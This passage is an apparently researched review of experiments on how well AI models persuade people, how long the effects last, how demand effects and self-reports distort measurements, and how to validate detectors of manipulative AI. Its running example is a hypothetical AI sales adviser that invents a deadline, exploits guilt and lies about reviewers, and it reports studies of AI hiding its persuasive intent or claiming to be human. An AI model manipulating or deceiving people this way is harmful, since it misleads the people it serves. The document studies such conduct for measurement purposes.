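In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted all 6,923 participants in their experiments comparing AI and human persuaders, which ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, the conversations covered ten British policy proposals and lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers averaged three ratings of the proposal each time. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

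The AI models were told to persuade by providing information, and one version could write only as fast and as much as a human. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows each human group's immediate effect compared with a neutral conversation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
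| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |

At follow-up, 2,782 people, about 69% of the participants in these three experiments, rated the same proposals again. The median time since their conversations was ten months overall and about five months in the third experiment. The researchers recomputed the immediate effects using only the conversations they could follow up. The last two columns treat these immediate effects as exact because their errors are small compared with those at follow-up.

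| | Straight after | At follow-up (95% confidence interval) | Retention ratio | Rough range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% | 3% to 26% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% | −15% to 26% |
| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 points | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% | 9% to 43% |

(Dividing 1.9 by 12.9 gives 15%. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report 14%, presumably from unrounded figures.)

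Only the AI's effect was still detectable. This doesn't show that it faded more slowly than the human persuaders' effect, which was smaller to begin with and so would be harder to detect after the same percentage decline. If both had retained 20%, the AI's remaining effect would be 2.6 points and the human persuaders' would be 1.5, a difference of 1.1 points. All three figures lie within the confidence intervals.

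Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated bounds. They had not preregistered the follow-up (publicly committed to an analysis before collecting the data), but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis.

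In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect, and the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.4 pence (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

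This result doesn't show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes. The AI's effect on attitudes shrank to 14% of its original size. If the AI's lead had shrunk as much, it would be about 2 pence, well within the interval. A second donation also measures whether people would repeat the act, and the charity keeps the first donation whether or not they do.

### Why a single half-life does not fit

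A convenient way to compare follow-ups with different delays is the half-life, the time in which an effect falls by half. If an effect loses the same share of its remaining size every month, then

half-life = delay × 0.693 / ln(1 / retention ratio)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For a ratio of 36% after one month, the half-life is 0.693 / ln(1 / 0.36), or about 0.7 months. The table applies the formula to the follow-ups that measured some fading.

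| Follow-up | Delay | Retention ratio | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, moral views | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% | 0.6 and 1.1 months |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, political attitudes | 1 month | 36% and 42% | 0.7 and 0.8 months |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% | 1.4 months |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, political attitudes | About 10 months | 1.9 / 12.9 | 3.6 months |

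A single exponential curve can't fit both the one-month and ten-month results for political attitudes. If 42% of an effect remained after each month, an effect of 12.9 points would fall to 12.9 × 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.002 points, after ten months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured 1.9 points. Their result implies a half-life of 3.6 months, which would leave 82% of the effect after one month, about twice the share that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found.

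Sampling error at the later follow-up is too small to explain this gap. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, where only 0.4 of the 12.9 points remain, the half-life would be 2 months, and 71% of the effect would survive the first month. The shorter delay for some participants cannot explain the gap either. If everyone had answered after five months instead of ten, the half-life would be 1.8 months, and 68% would survive the first month.

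The figures would fit together if most of an effect faded quickly and the rest lasted. Suppose 15% of the effect is permanent and the other 85% has a half-life of 0.55 months, or about two and a half weeks. After one month, 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 39% remains, and after ten months about 15% does. This seems plausible, since people may soon forget most of the arguments they heard but remember the few that mattered to them. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit two points like these, so the good fit is not evidence for this explanation.

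The points also come from different experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up conversations with GPT-4o, which used one of eight persuasion strategies chosen at random. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used mostly newer models and always told them to provide information, and the conversations were longer. Participants could also take part several times, and some discussed the same issue more than once. The conversations in this second study may therefore have had more durable effects. A researcher could find out by running one experiment and following up a random third of the participants after one month, another third after three months and the rest after ten.

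How much fading matters depends on when the person acts. For a vote a month after the conversation, the relevant measure is the share of the effect that remains after a month. Researchers who use this measure as an outcome criterion need much larger samples, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size. An effect that has shrunk to 40% of its original size requires about 6 times as many participants (1 / 0.4²), and one that has shrunk to 14% requires about 51 times as many. If only 69% of participants return for the follow-up, researchers have to recruit about 45% more people.

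### Whether manipulated beliefs fade faster

Some researchers may suspect that manipulation matters less in the long run than its immediate effects suggest, because it works by getting around careful thought, and opinions formed without careful thought don't last. If so, an experiment that measures opinions right after the conversation will overstate the lasting effect of conversations that a detector flags as manipulative.

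The claim about careful thought comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. In this model, people weigh a message's arguments when they are able and motivated to think about it (the central route). Otherwise they rely on cues such as how expert or likeable the speaker seems (the peripheral route). Opinions formed by the central route tend to last longer, because people have connected them with other things they know and can recall the reasons for them. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) found that opinions also last longer in people who enjoy thinking.

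This is good evidence that thought helps opinions last, but it is much less clear that manipulation prevents thought. False urgency does if it gets the driver to order before midnight without reading the reviews. A guilt appeal may do the opposite and keep her awake thinking about her children. Deception can also work through careful reasoning. If she believes the lie that the reviewers have a grudge against the manufacturer, it is logical for her to ignore their complaints, and her conclusion may last as long as she believes the lie.

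An effect can grow over time. In the sleeper effect, people at first discount a message because they distrust its source, but later remember the message and forget the source. The driver might dismiss the remark about the reviewers because the adviser is so pushy. A month later, she may remember hearing that those reviews are unreliable, but not who told her. The retention ratio would then be above 1, and an experiment that stopped after ten minutes would miss most of the harm. The sleeper effect appears only when the message itself is convincing and memorable and people have a strong reason to reject it at first.

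Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues noted that their AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have given people less opportunity to examine its claims than human persuaders' shorter, slower messages did. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. They found no sign of this, since the AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

This result is only weak evidence against the argument. The confidence intervals are so wide that the AI's effect could have faded somewhat faster than the humans' without the follow-up showing it. It is also unclear whether people thought less about the AI's messages, and the AI was instructed to inform people rather than pressure them. The result mainly shows that the effect of a fast and very effective persuader is not necessarily short-lived.

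Chen and colleagues' experiment tested a form of deception more directly by having the chatbot tell some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The lie made the chatbot no more persuasive, either straight after the conversation (0.00 scale points, with a standard error of 0.033) or five weeks later (0.018, with a standard error of 0.038). Because the chatbot used the same arguments in both conditions and the lie had no initial effect that could fade, the experiment can't show how long people keep a belief that rests on a lie.

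### Repeated conversations

All of these follow-ups except the one on moral views, where participants discussed 20 dilemmas, mainly measured the effect of one or two conversations on a given topic. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may hear its arguments again before the first effect has faded. If each conversation adds the same effect and a constant share of the total survives until the next one, the effect straight after each conversation eventually approaches

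effect of one conversation / (1 − share that survives)

With monthly conversations and a retention ratio of 39%, the total effect would level off at 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6 times the effect of a single conversation. If the conversations were weekly and 80% of the effect remained from one to the next, the total would level off at 5 times. A 10-point effect would then grow to 50 points, which is hardly believable on a scale from 0 to 100. Later conversations probably add less, because the AI repeats itself or because the people who were easy to persuade have already changed their minds. An experiment with only one conversation can't measure how much less.

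In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person kept the same model and topic throughout. Participants began by stating their position in at least 50 words, and the AI had instructions to point out fallacies in their arguments. After every conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a related charity.

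*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that most people's conviction changed little from week to week, and those who were highly convinced after the first conversation rarely became much less so. People's ratings of how much their opinions had changed varied more, and many were fairly high. The researchers interpret these ratings as a sense of having been influenced, not as direct evidence of a lasting change of mind.

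The results do not establish that four conversations had no more effect than one, or that they had no effect at all. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the starting level already includes any change it caused. If that conversation lowered someone's conviction from 90 to 70 and the later ones kept it there, the data would show a stable 70. Participants also opened every session with a new statement, so "initial arguments" could mean that week's arguments rather than those from the first week. Everyone talked to an AI, so there is no control group to show how conviction would have developed without one.

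Dropout was also heavy. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations and 770 (29%) remained after quality checks. People who found the AI irritating or the topic dull probably left earlier, and they may have reacted differently from those who stayed. The researchers didn't contact participants after the fourth week, so the project can't show whether four conversations have a more lasting effect than one. To test that, they would need to ask for people's opinions before the first conversation, randomly assign them to one persuasive conversation, four persuasive conversations or four neutral ones, and question all three groups again a few months after the last conversation.

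## When participants answer as they think researchers want

Participants know they are taking part in a study, which weakens both immediate ratings and follow-ups. Suppose the bus driver talks to the adviser for ten minutes and then raises her rating of tablet A from 48 to 61. The researchers asked her about tablet A, gave her an AI that kept praising it, and then asked her about it again. She may have guessed that they hoped her rating would rise, and added some of those 13 points to please them.

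A demand effect is a change in participants' answers or behaviour caused by their guesses about what the researchers want. If demand effects are large, an outcome criterion partly measures participants' willingness to help the researchers. A manipulation detector could then do well against that criterion by flagging conversations in which the AI made its aim obvious, whether or not those conversations changed anyone's mind.

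The psychiatrist Martin Orne described the problem in 1962. He defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues included campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter and the laboratory itself. According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, Orne was struck by how helpful participants were. They believed in the importance of science and tried to advance it by playing the "good subject".

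### Demand effects and their relatives

Other habits also distort ratings, sometimes in the opposite direction.

| Habit | What the driver does | Effect on the measured persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | Rates tablet A higher because she thinks the researchers hope she will | Usually too large |
| Inattention | Clicks anywhere on the slider to finish sooner | Too small |
| Consistency | Stays near 48 because she gave that answer ten minutes ago | Too small |
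| Social desirability | Favours the tablet that a responsible bus driver would take | Too large or too small, depending on which tablet that is |
| Politeness towards the AI | Avoids contradicting an adviser that was kind to her | Too large, if she wouldn't act on the rating |

Inattention also protects against demand effects, since someone who skims the instructions is unlikely to work out the hypothesis.

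Politeness towards the AI is harder to classify because it also happens outside experiments. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) point out in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* that if employees try harder because they sense that their employer wants them to, a researcher studying the total effect of pay may want to include that response. Likewise, if the driver orders tablet A so as not to disappoint the adviser, the order is a real effect of the conversation, because the shop has made a sale and she will take the tablet. If she only moves a slider out of politeness, her rating has no further consequences. Researchers could estimate how much politeness affects ratings by telling a random half of participants that the AI will never see their final rating.

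### Why a persuasive AI gives the hypothesis away

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, explain why participants in an ordinary online experiment may struggle to guess its purpose. Each person usually sees only one version of the material and would have to imagine the others. Unrelated questions surround the experiment, and no researcher is present whose tone or expression could reveal its purpose.

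A persuasive AI removes much of this protection. It argues for one side for ten minutes, so participants can tell which way the researchers expect them to move without working out much of the study's design. They may also see the AI as the researchers' representative, which would bring back some of the social pressure of the laboratory.

A neutral conversation about football contains no such hint. Demand can therefore raise ratings in the treatment group but not in the control group, and subtracting the control group's change then doesn't remove the effect of demand. Random assignment doesn't help either, because the treatment itself creates the demand.

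Asking for a rating both before and after the conversation makes the purpose even more obvious. The evidence on whether this inflates effects is mixed. Jordan and colleagues found slightly smaller effects when they asked twice, while McDonald and Hanmer found larger ones. Such comparisons show only the net result of two opposing errors, because participants may keep their second rating close to the first to be consistent, or move it away to give researchers the result they seem to want. If each error shifts the average by 2 points, the two cancel out and asking twice gives the same average as asking once, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither error exists. The balance could also shift later, for example if participants forget their first rating but remember which side the AI took.

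Having already made a decision does not seem to make people much more willing to please researchers, at least when the researchers state openly what they want. In one experiment by de Quidt and colleagues, people made the same decision twice, and the researchers asked them for a higher or lower choice only the second time. Participants responded to this request about as strongly as people in earlier experiments who had decided only once.

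### Telling participants the hypothesis

If demand effects are common, people who know the hypothesis should confirm it more strongly than people who don't. Mummolo and Peterson tested this by repeating five published designs in five online surveys with more than 12,000 participants. In one design, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and the text either did or didn't emphasize free speech. The other designs were about the choice of partisan news, an attack on a country that was or wasn't a democracy, welfare for an unlucky or a lazy recipient, and job applicants with stereotypically white or Black names.

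The test has three steps:

1. Randomly assign people to the original treatment or control condition.
2. Independently of that, randomly assign them to learn nothing about the hypothesis or to learn something about it. Depending on the survey, this was a hint, a full statement, one of two opposite hypotheses, or a full statement with a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported it.
3. Subtract the treatment effect among people who learned nothing from the effect among people who learned the hypothesis.

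Suppose emphasizing free speech raises support for the rally by 10 points among people who weren't told the hypothesis and by 14 points among people who were. Telling people the hypothesis then added 4 points to the measured effect.

Mummolo and Peterson found no such increase. Full statements in the first survey raised the share of people who could pick the right hypothesis from a list by 14 and 19 percentage points, but the treatment effects did not grow. In one of the news experiments, the effect even shrank, but this result was borderline and did not recur. The bonus made a difference only on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where it increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 points and the effect in the welfare experiment by 5 points, a borderline result. It had no detectable effect among participants from the survey company Qualtrics. So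 some people can produce a demand effect when researchers pay them to, but there was no sign that they do so unprompted.

Many participants did not take in what the researchers told them, which weakens the test. If a statement makes an extra 19% of people aware of the hypothesis, and each of them shifts their answers 10 points toward it, the average effect grows by only 1.9 points. A small average change could therefore hide a large change in a minority of participants.

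Some participants also guess the hypothesis without help. A third of those told nothing about it picked the right one from a list of six or seven, while random guessing would give about 15%. Mummolo and Peterson therefore compared the treatment effect in a survey's second experiment between people who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first and people who had not. Among people told nothing, the effect was 6 points larger for correct guessers, on outcomes rescaled to 0–100. The standard error was 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

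Correct guessers made up about 38% of the sample, so even if demand effects caused the whole 6 points, they would inflate the average effect by only two or three points. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that demand effects are unlikely to matter except in studies of very small effects. But a larger share of participants probably guess the purpose of a persuasion experiment. If 90% of the treatment group guessed it and nobody in the neutral group did, 6 points per guesser would add 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points to the average effect.

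*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a newer test of the same kind, with 2,254 participants in three preregistered experiments. The participants were experienced users of the recruitment platform Prolific, who might be especially good at guessing hypotheses, but there was again no sign that revealing the hypothesis changed what they did. Earlier studies had found demand effects consistently only in small groups of students tested in person and where the cues were especially pronounced, as a persuasive AI may well be.

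### Asking for higher and lower answers

De Quidt and colleagues took a different approach. They deliberately created demand in both directions to find out how far it could move people. Their starting point is the answer a person would give with no wish to please the researchers, which they call the natural action. Demand can push the observed answer above or below it, so

measured effect = true effect + demand in the treatment group − demand in the control group

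They illustrate this with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to another. Suppose a participant would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. But he infers that the researchers want generosity when the recipient knows and selfishness when the recipient doesn't, so he gives $5 in the first case and nothing in the second. The $5 difference appears to show how the recipient's knowledge affects natural giving, but it is entirely a demand effect.

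In their model, a participant chooses the answer that maximises

own value of the answer + answer × wish to please × belief about the aim

The participant's belief about what the researchers want runs from −1 (certain that they want a low answer) to +1 (certain that they want a high one). The demand effect disappears if the participant has no idea what the researchers want or doesn't care.

The method randomly assigns people to a request for a higher answer or a request for a lower one, and treats the two group averages as bounds on the natural average. This relies on two assumptions. First, a request must shift people's answers in the requested direction or not at all. When de Quidt and colleagues had people decide once without a request and once with a strong one, about 65% shifted as requested, 30% did not shift and 5% shifted the opposite way. Second, the natural average must lie between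 the two group averages. In the model, this holds if people want to please the researchers and learn at least as much about the researchers' aim from the request as from the experiment's cues.

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 tasks, including dictator games, investments and repetitive work. In their weak requests to participants, the researchers said they expected people given these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. In their strong requests, they told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing so.

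| Request | Average gap between "more" and "less" | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.13 standard deviations | Near 0 to 0.29 |
| Strong | 0.6 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 |

The bounds on a treatment effect are wider than the bounds on a single average, because demand could work in opposite directions in the two conditions. The lower bound compares treated participants who were asked for a lower response with control participants who were asked for a higher one. The upper bound reverses the requests. In the work task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for a fixed payment or with an extra cent per 100 points. With strong requests, the effect of the extra pay could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.21 standard deviations. The lower bound is above zero, so demand alone cannot explain why people worked harder for money.

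De Quidt and colleagues believe that weak requests are enough for most studies, because an open statement is usually clearer than anything participants could infer for themselves. As a rough check, they looked at five dictator-game studies in which other researchers had varied anonymity or the presence of a white foreigner, both of which might create demand. These changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. In comparison, participants who received a weak request to give less gave 17% less than those who received a weak request to give more. With strong requests, the difference was 42%.

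In a persuasion experiment, weak requests may not shift answers enough to give valid bounds. After an AI has argued for tablet A for ten minutes, the driver learns little from being told "we expect you to rate it higher". A request for a lower rating would have to outweigh what she had already inferred about the study's aim from the conversation. Otherwise, her natural rating could lie below the supposed lower bound. A strong request, which asks for the rating as a favour, is probably more than enough, since researchers never ask for a favour in a normal experiment.

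### Demand in percentage points

Neither Mummolo and Peterson nor de Quidt and colleagues tested conversations with a persuasive AI, so applying their figures to one means assuming that people respond to demand in a similar way. Assume also that ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 28 points. The weak requests would then correspond to

0.13 × 28 = 3.6 percentage points

This is the gap between people asked for more and people asked for less, so under the model's assumptions, demand can shift the average in one condition by at most this much. If the neutral conversation creates no demand, demand accounts for at most 3.6 points of a measured persuasive effect. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI raised agreement by 12.9 points among people they later followed up, which would leave at least 9.3. In the worst case, demand raises ratings in the treatment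 group by 3.6 points and lowers them in the control group by the same amount. Together these shifts account for 7.3 points, which would still leave 5.6.

The same 3.6 points could swallow a 2-point difference between a manipulative AI and an honest one.

Other studies give different sizes for the shift.

| Evidence | Standard deviations | Points, if one standard deviation is 28 |
|---|---|---|
| De Quidt and colleagues, weak requests, average | 0.13 | 3.6 |
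| De Quidt and colleagues, weak requests, most sensitive task | 0.29 | 8.1 |
| De Quidt and colleagues, strong requests, average | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Winichakul and colleagues, strong requests, Mechanical Turk | 0.23 | 6.4 |
| Winichakul and colleagues, strong requests, Prolific | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| Meta-analysis of explicit demand cues | 0.21 | 5.9 |

The strong requests in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments could account for all 12.9 points, but later evidence makes a shift of that size less likely. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the same wording with 236 students, 756 people on Mechanical Turk and 732 on Prolific. The gap between responses to requests for more and requests for less was only about a third as large as in the earlier experiments. They suggest that the participant pool, the design or their quality checks may explain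 the difference.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* is the main evidence against dismissing demand effects altogether. It combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found that explicit cues shifted responses toward the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effects varied between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any single experiment.

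De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally sufficient. That seems right when the question is whether AI can persuade people at all. The meta-analysis doesn't contradict it, since a 6-point shift is less than half of a 12.9-point effect. But testing a detector may require comparing two AIs whose effects differ by only a few points, and a small bias could then determine the result.

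A research team could measure demand effects in its own experiment instead of using these figures. Just before the final rating, it would tell half of the people who had talked to the adviser that it expects them to rate tablet A higher than they normally would, and tell the other half that it expects them to rate it lower. If ratings before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, about 330 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3.6-point gap between the groups. Doing the same in the control condition would double the total number of participants.

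### When demand cancels out

Suppose a manipulative adviser and an honest one both argue for tablet A. The manipulative one raises ratings by 11 points and the honest one by 9. If demand effects add 3 points in both conditions, the researchers measure 14 and 12. Both measured effects are too large, but the difference between them is still 2 points.

This works only if participants in the two conditions are equally likely to guess the aim and equally willing to act on it. A pushy adviser could make the aim more obvious. Suppose 85% of its customers guess the hypothesis, compared with 50% of the honest adviser's, and guessing raises a customer's score by 5 points. Demand then adds an average of 4.25 points in one condition and 2.5 in the other, so the conditions differ by 1.75 points even if the advisers are equally persuasive.

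The bias could also go the other way. An adviser that hides its aim well may persuade people without giving them a hypothesis to confirm. Demand effects would then add more to the measured influence of an honest adviser that states its aim openly. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books, fewer participants reported bias when the AI hid its intent than when it persuaded openly. Noticing that an AI favours certain books probably makes it easier to guess what the researchers hope to find, though the two aren't the same.

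People who share a belief about the study's aim may still respond to it differently. If the manipulative adviser has already moved someone to 95, they can barely raise their answer further to please the researchers, while someone at 60 can raise it a lot. De Quidt and colleagues found a comparable difference in the key-pressing task, where strong requests shifted unpaid effort about 3.5 times as much as paid effort.

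Demand effects bias the results most when the two AIs argue for opposite sides, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements. If each AI moves people 9 points toward its side and demand effects add 3 in the same direction, the measured gap between the groups is 24 points instead of 18. This 6-point bias is twice as large as it would be with a neutral control group.

Winichakul and colleagues tested how much unequal demand between conditions can distort results. For each of four well-known results in behavioural economics, they compared people asked for a high answer in one condition with people asked for a low answer in the other. Three of the results are real differences, such as people wanting more money to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. Among the students, opposing requests shrank this gap from $1.29 to $0.93 for a ticket with a 10% chance of winning.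 The requests did not eliminate or reverse any of the three differences in any group of participants.

The fourth result was a true null, meaning that people behave the same in both conditions. Participants could move money from an earlier date to a later one, and whether the earlier date is today or tomorrow normally makes no difference. In the large online samples, opposing requests created a statistically significant difference. In studies that compare a manipulative AI with an equally persuasive honest one, a small imbalance in demand could likewise make the two look unequal or hide a real difference between them. Large samples do not protect against this, since they make small biases easier to detect along with small effects.

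One remedy is to tell both groups that the researchers expect higher ratings for tablet A. A pushy adviser then gives its customers little extra information about the aim. De Quidt and colleagues show that this can reduce bias from differing beliefs about the aim, though not from differing willingness to please. They also recommend repeating the comparison with both groups asked for lower answers. In the key-pressing task, their estimates of the effect of pay using this method were all within 10% of the ordinary estimate.

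### Asking about the purpose

Researchers often ask participants at the end of a study what they thought it was about. *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding*, a study of how people remember to do things later, used a standard scale for this. Participants rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as "I had a good idea about what the hypotheses were in this research". An average below 4 counts as a sign that participants were unclear about the hypothesis. They then answered an open question about what they thought the researchers were trying to demonstrate.

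When asked what a persuasion study was about, most participants will probably say that the researchers wanted to see whether an AI could change their mind. A correct guess makes demand effects possible but doesn't show that they occurred, since Mummolo and Peterson found that people who knew the hypothesis generally did not act on it. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly could bias the results, because the AI may influence who guesses correctly, and the remaining treatment group would then no longer be comparable with the control group. It is more useful to compare the share of correct guesses among participants who talked to a manipulative AI with the share among those who talked to an honest one. If the shares are similar, there is less reason to worry that unequal demand effects explain a difference in persuasion.

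Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, proposed a more informative check, in which researchers describe the procedure to people who do not go through it and ask them to answer as if they had. For the tablet study, researchers could show people the opening question, explain that an AI then argued for tablet A, and ask what final rating a participant would give. If the guesses rise by 12 points and the real ratings by 13, people can predict the result almost exactly from the description alone. The real participants may then have only been giving the answer they thought was expected, or the arguments may have persuaded them, as people correctly predicted. If the guesses bear no relation to the real results, demand is unlikely to explain those results.

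### Real stakes

De Quidt and colleagues tested whether people do researchers fewer favours when it costs them money. They randomly assigned participants to play several games for real or imaginary money. Participants responded to requests about as strongly in both cases, and if anything slightly more strongly with real money. The sums were small, and people may also have felt that they owed more to researchers who paid them. The key-pressing task gave some evidence that money reduces these favours, but only for strong requests.

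Demand effects can therefore also influence whether participants sign a petition or donate from a bonus. These outcomes may still be better than a rating because the participant has actually done something. If the driver spends her own money on tablet A to please the researchers, she has still bought the tablet. But the researchers would be wrong to infer that customers who don't know of any study would buy it too.

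### Waiting, and hiding the connection

Demand is a less convincing explanation for effects that last for months. To keep giving the answers they think researchers want, participants have to remember which side the AI took and still care about pleasing the researchers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a detectable effect of the AI after about ten months, and it is hard to believe that many participants were still trying to please them by then.

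The argument is weaker when little of the effect remains. The follow-up effect was 1.9 points, less than the 3.6 points that weak requests might produce. An invitation from the same researchers, with the same questions, may also remind participants of the study. If 20% recalled which side the AI had taken and each of them added 5 points, demand would account for 1 of the 1.9 points. Researchers could check this by asking participants, after their final rating, what they remember of the conversation.

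Asking the same question again months later can also create a demand effect, because participants may conclude that the researchers are testing whether their opinions are stable and try to repeat their last answer. Mummolo and Peterson report that Druckman and Leeper (2012) worried about this in a study of how long persuasion lasts, and asked a key question only in the final survey.

A disguised follow-up addresses the memory problem more directly. The researchers invite people to what looks like an unrelated survey, with a different title and sender, and place the question about tablets among twenty others on shopping and sleep. Someone who doesn't connect the two surveys has no reason to try to please the first research team. The disguise can fail if the wording is too familiar, and it requires deceiving people about who is asking and why. Mummolo and Peterson argue that such deception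 may often be unnecessary, because knowing the hypothesis made little difference to participants' responses in their experiments. The case for deception is stronger when testing a detector, where small differences matter.

A disguised survey alone can't separate demand effects from fading opinions. If the effect is 12 points immediately after the conversation and 5 in a disguised survey a week later, the 7-point drop could mean that opinions faded, that participants stopped answering to please the researchers, or both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to randomly assign half the participants to a follow-up openly linked to the study and half to a disguised one in the same week. If the effect is 9 points in the open survey and 5 in the disguised one, then 4 points depend on participants recognising the study. Detecting a 4-point gap would take about 2,200 returning participants,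 and a 1-point gap about 35,000, even if first and last ratings still correlated at 0.8.

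## Whether people can tell that they were influenced

Asking people whether an adviser changed their minds is much cheaper than running disguised surveys with thousands of returning participants. It also gives each conversation its own score, which the usual check of criterion validity requires and comparisons between groups can't provide. But "Did the adviser influence you?" combines several questions, and people are better at answering some of them than others.

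### One customer, four answers

Suppose the bus driver orders tablet A after the adviser gives her a false deadline, makes a remark about her children and falsely tells her that the critical reviewers had a grudge. Suppose also that only the lie about the reviewers changed her decision, although no researcher could know this. A week later, a researcher interviews her.

| Self-report | What the researcher asks | Her answer |
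|---|---|---|
| Noticing an attempt | Whether the adviser tried to influence her | Yes, because the midnight deadline was an obvious sales trick |
| Noticing an effect | Whether the adviser changed what she bought | No, because she made up her own mind about the reviews |
| Objecting | Whether she minds how the adviser treated her | Yes, because it had no business mentioning her children |
| Endorsing after full disclosure | Whether she stands by her order, now that she knows the shop's instructions and the truth about the reviewers | Yes, because she falls asleep quickly and wakes up fresh |

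All four answers are sincere, but they concern different parts of what happened. She noticed the deadline and objected to the remark about her children, but neither affected her, and she missed the lie that did. Her endorsement depends on how well she has slept. If she had been among the 30% who feel groggy, she might have regretted the order, even though the conversation would have been the same.

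A detector that flagged only the lie about the reviewers would have found the message that influenced her. It would look wrong if we checked it against her report of an effect. Her objection would make it look right, but only because she was objecting to something other than the message's influence on her.

### Why people misjudge what moved them

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they offer a plausible theory, much as an observer would. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

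By this account, people can correctly report an influence if they already believe that such things affect choices. The driver knows that discounts persuade people to buy, so she can correctly say that a discount swayed her. She is less likely to name something she doesn't think of as an influence, such as which tablet the adviser described first.

People also give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. A fluent explanation of a purchase is therefore poor evidence of what caused it.

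Another bias makes people think they are harder to influence than others. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect, after finding that people expected the media to sway others more than themselves. The driver may agree that AI advisers manipulate customers but still deny that one manipulated her.

### Co-writing with an opinionated model

In an early experiment with a language model, many people noticed neither the model's slant nor its influence on them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, which the researchers had prompted to argue for one side.

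Afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable model said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On average, the favourable model moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, each in the direction of its slant.

| Participants' judgement of the assistant | Model shared their view | Model opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
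| Suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| It inspired or changed their thinking and argument | 34% | About 20% |

The evidence that people failed to notice the attempt is fairly strong. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side, so few participants could have seen a balanced set. But the question asked about "balanced and reasonable" suggestions together, so some people may have agreed only because the suggestions seemed reasonable.

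There is less evidence that people failed to notice an effect. The 10-point rise in favourable answers could have come from a small minority who changed their minds while everyone else kept their opinion. In that case, most people who denied being influenced would have been right. To show that people are wrong about whether they were influenced, researchers need to measure how much each person's opinion changed.

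### Summaries that people underrated

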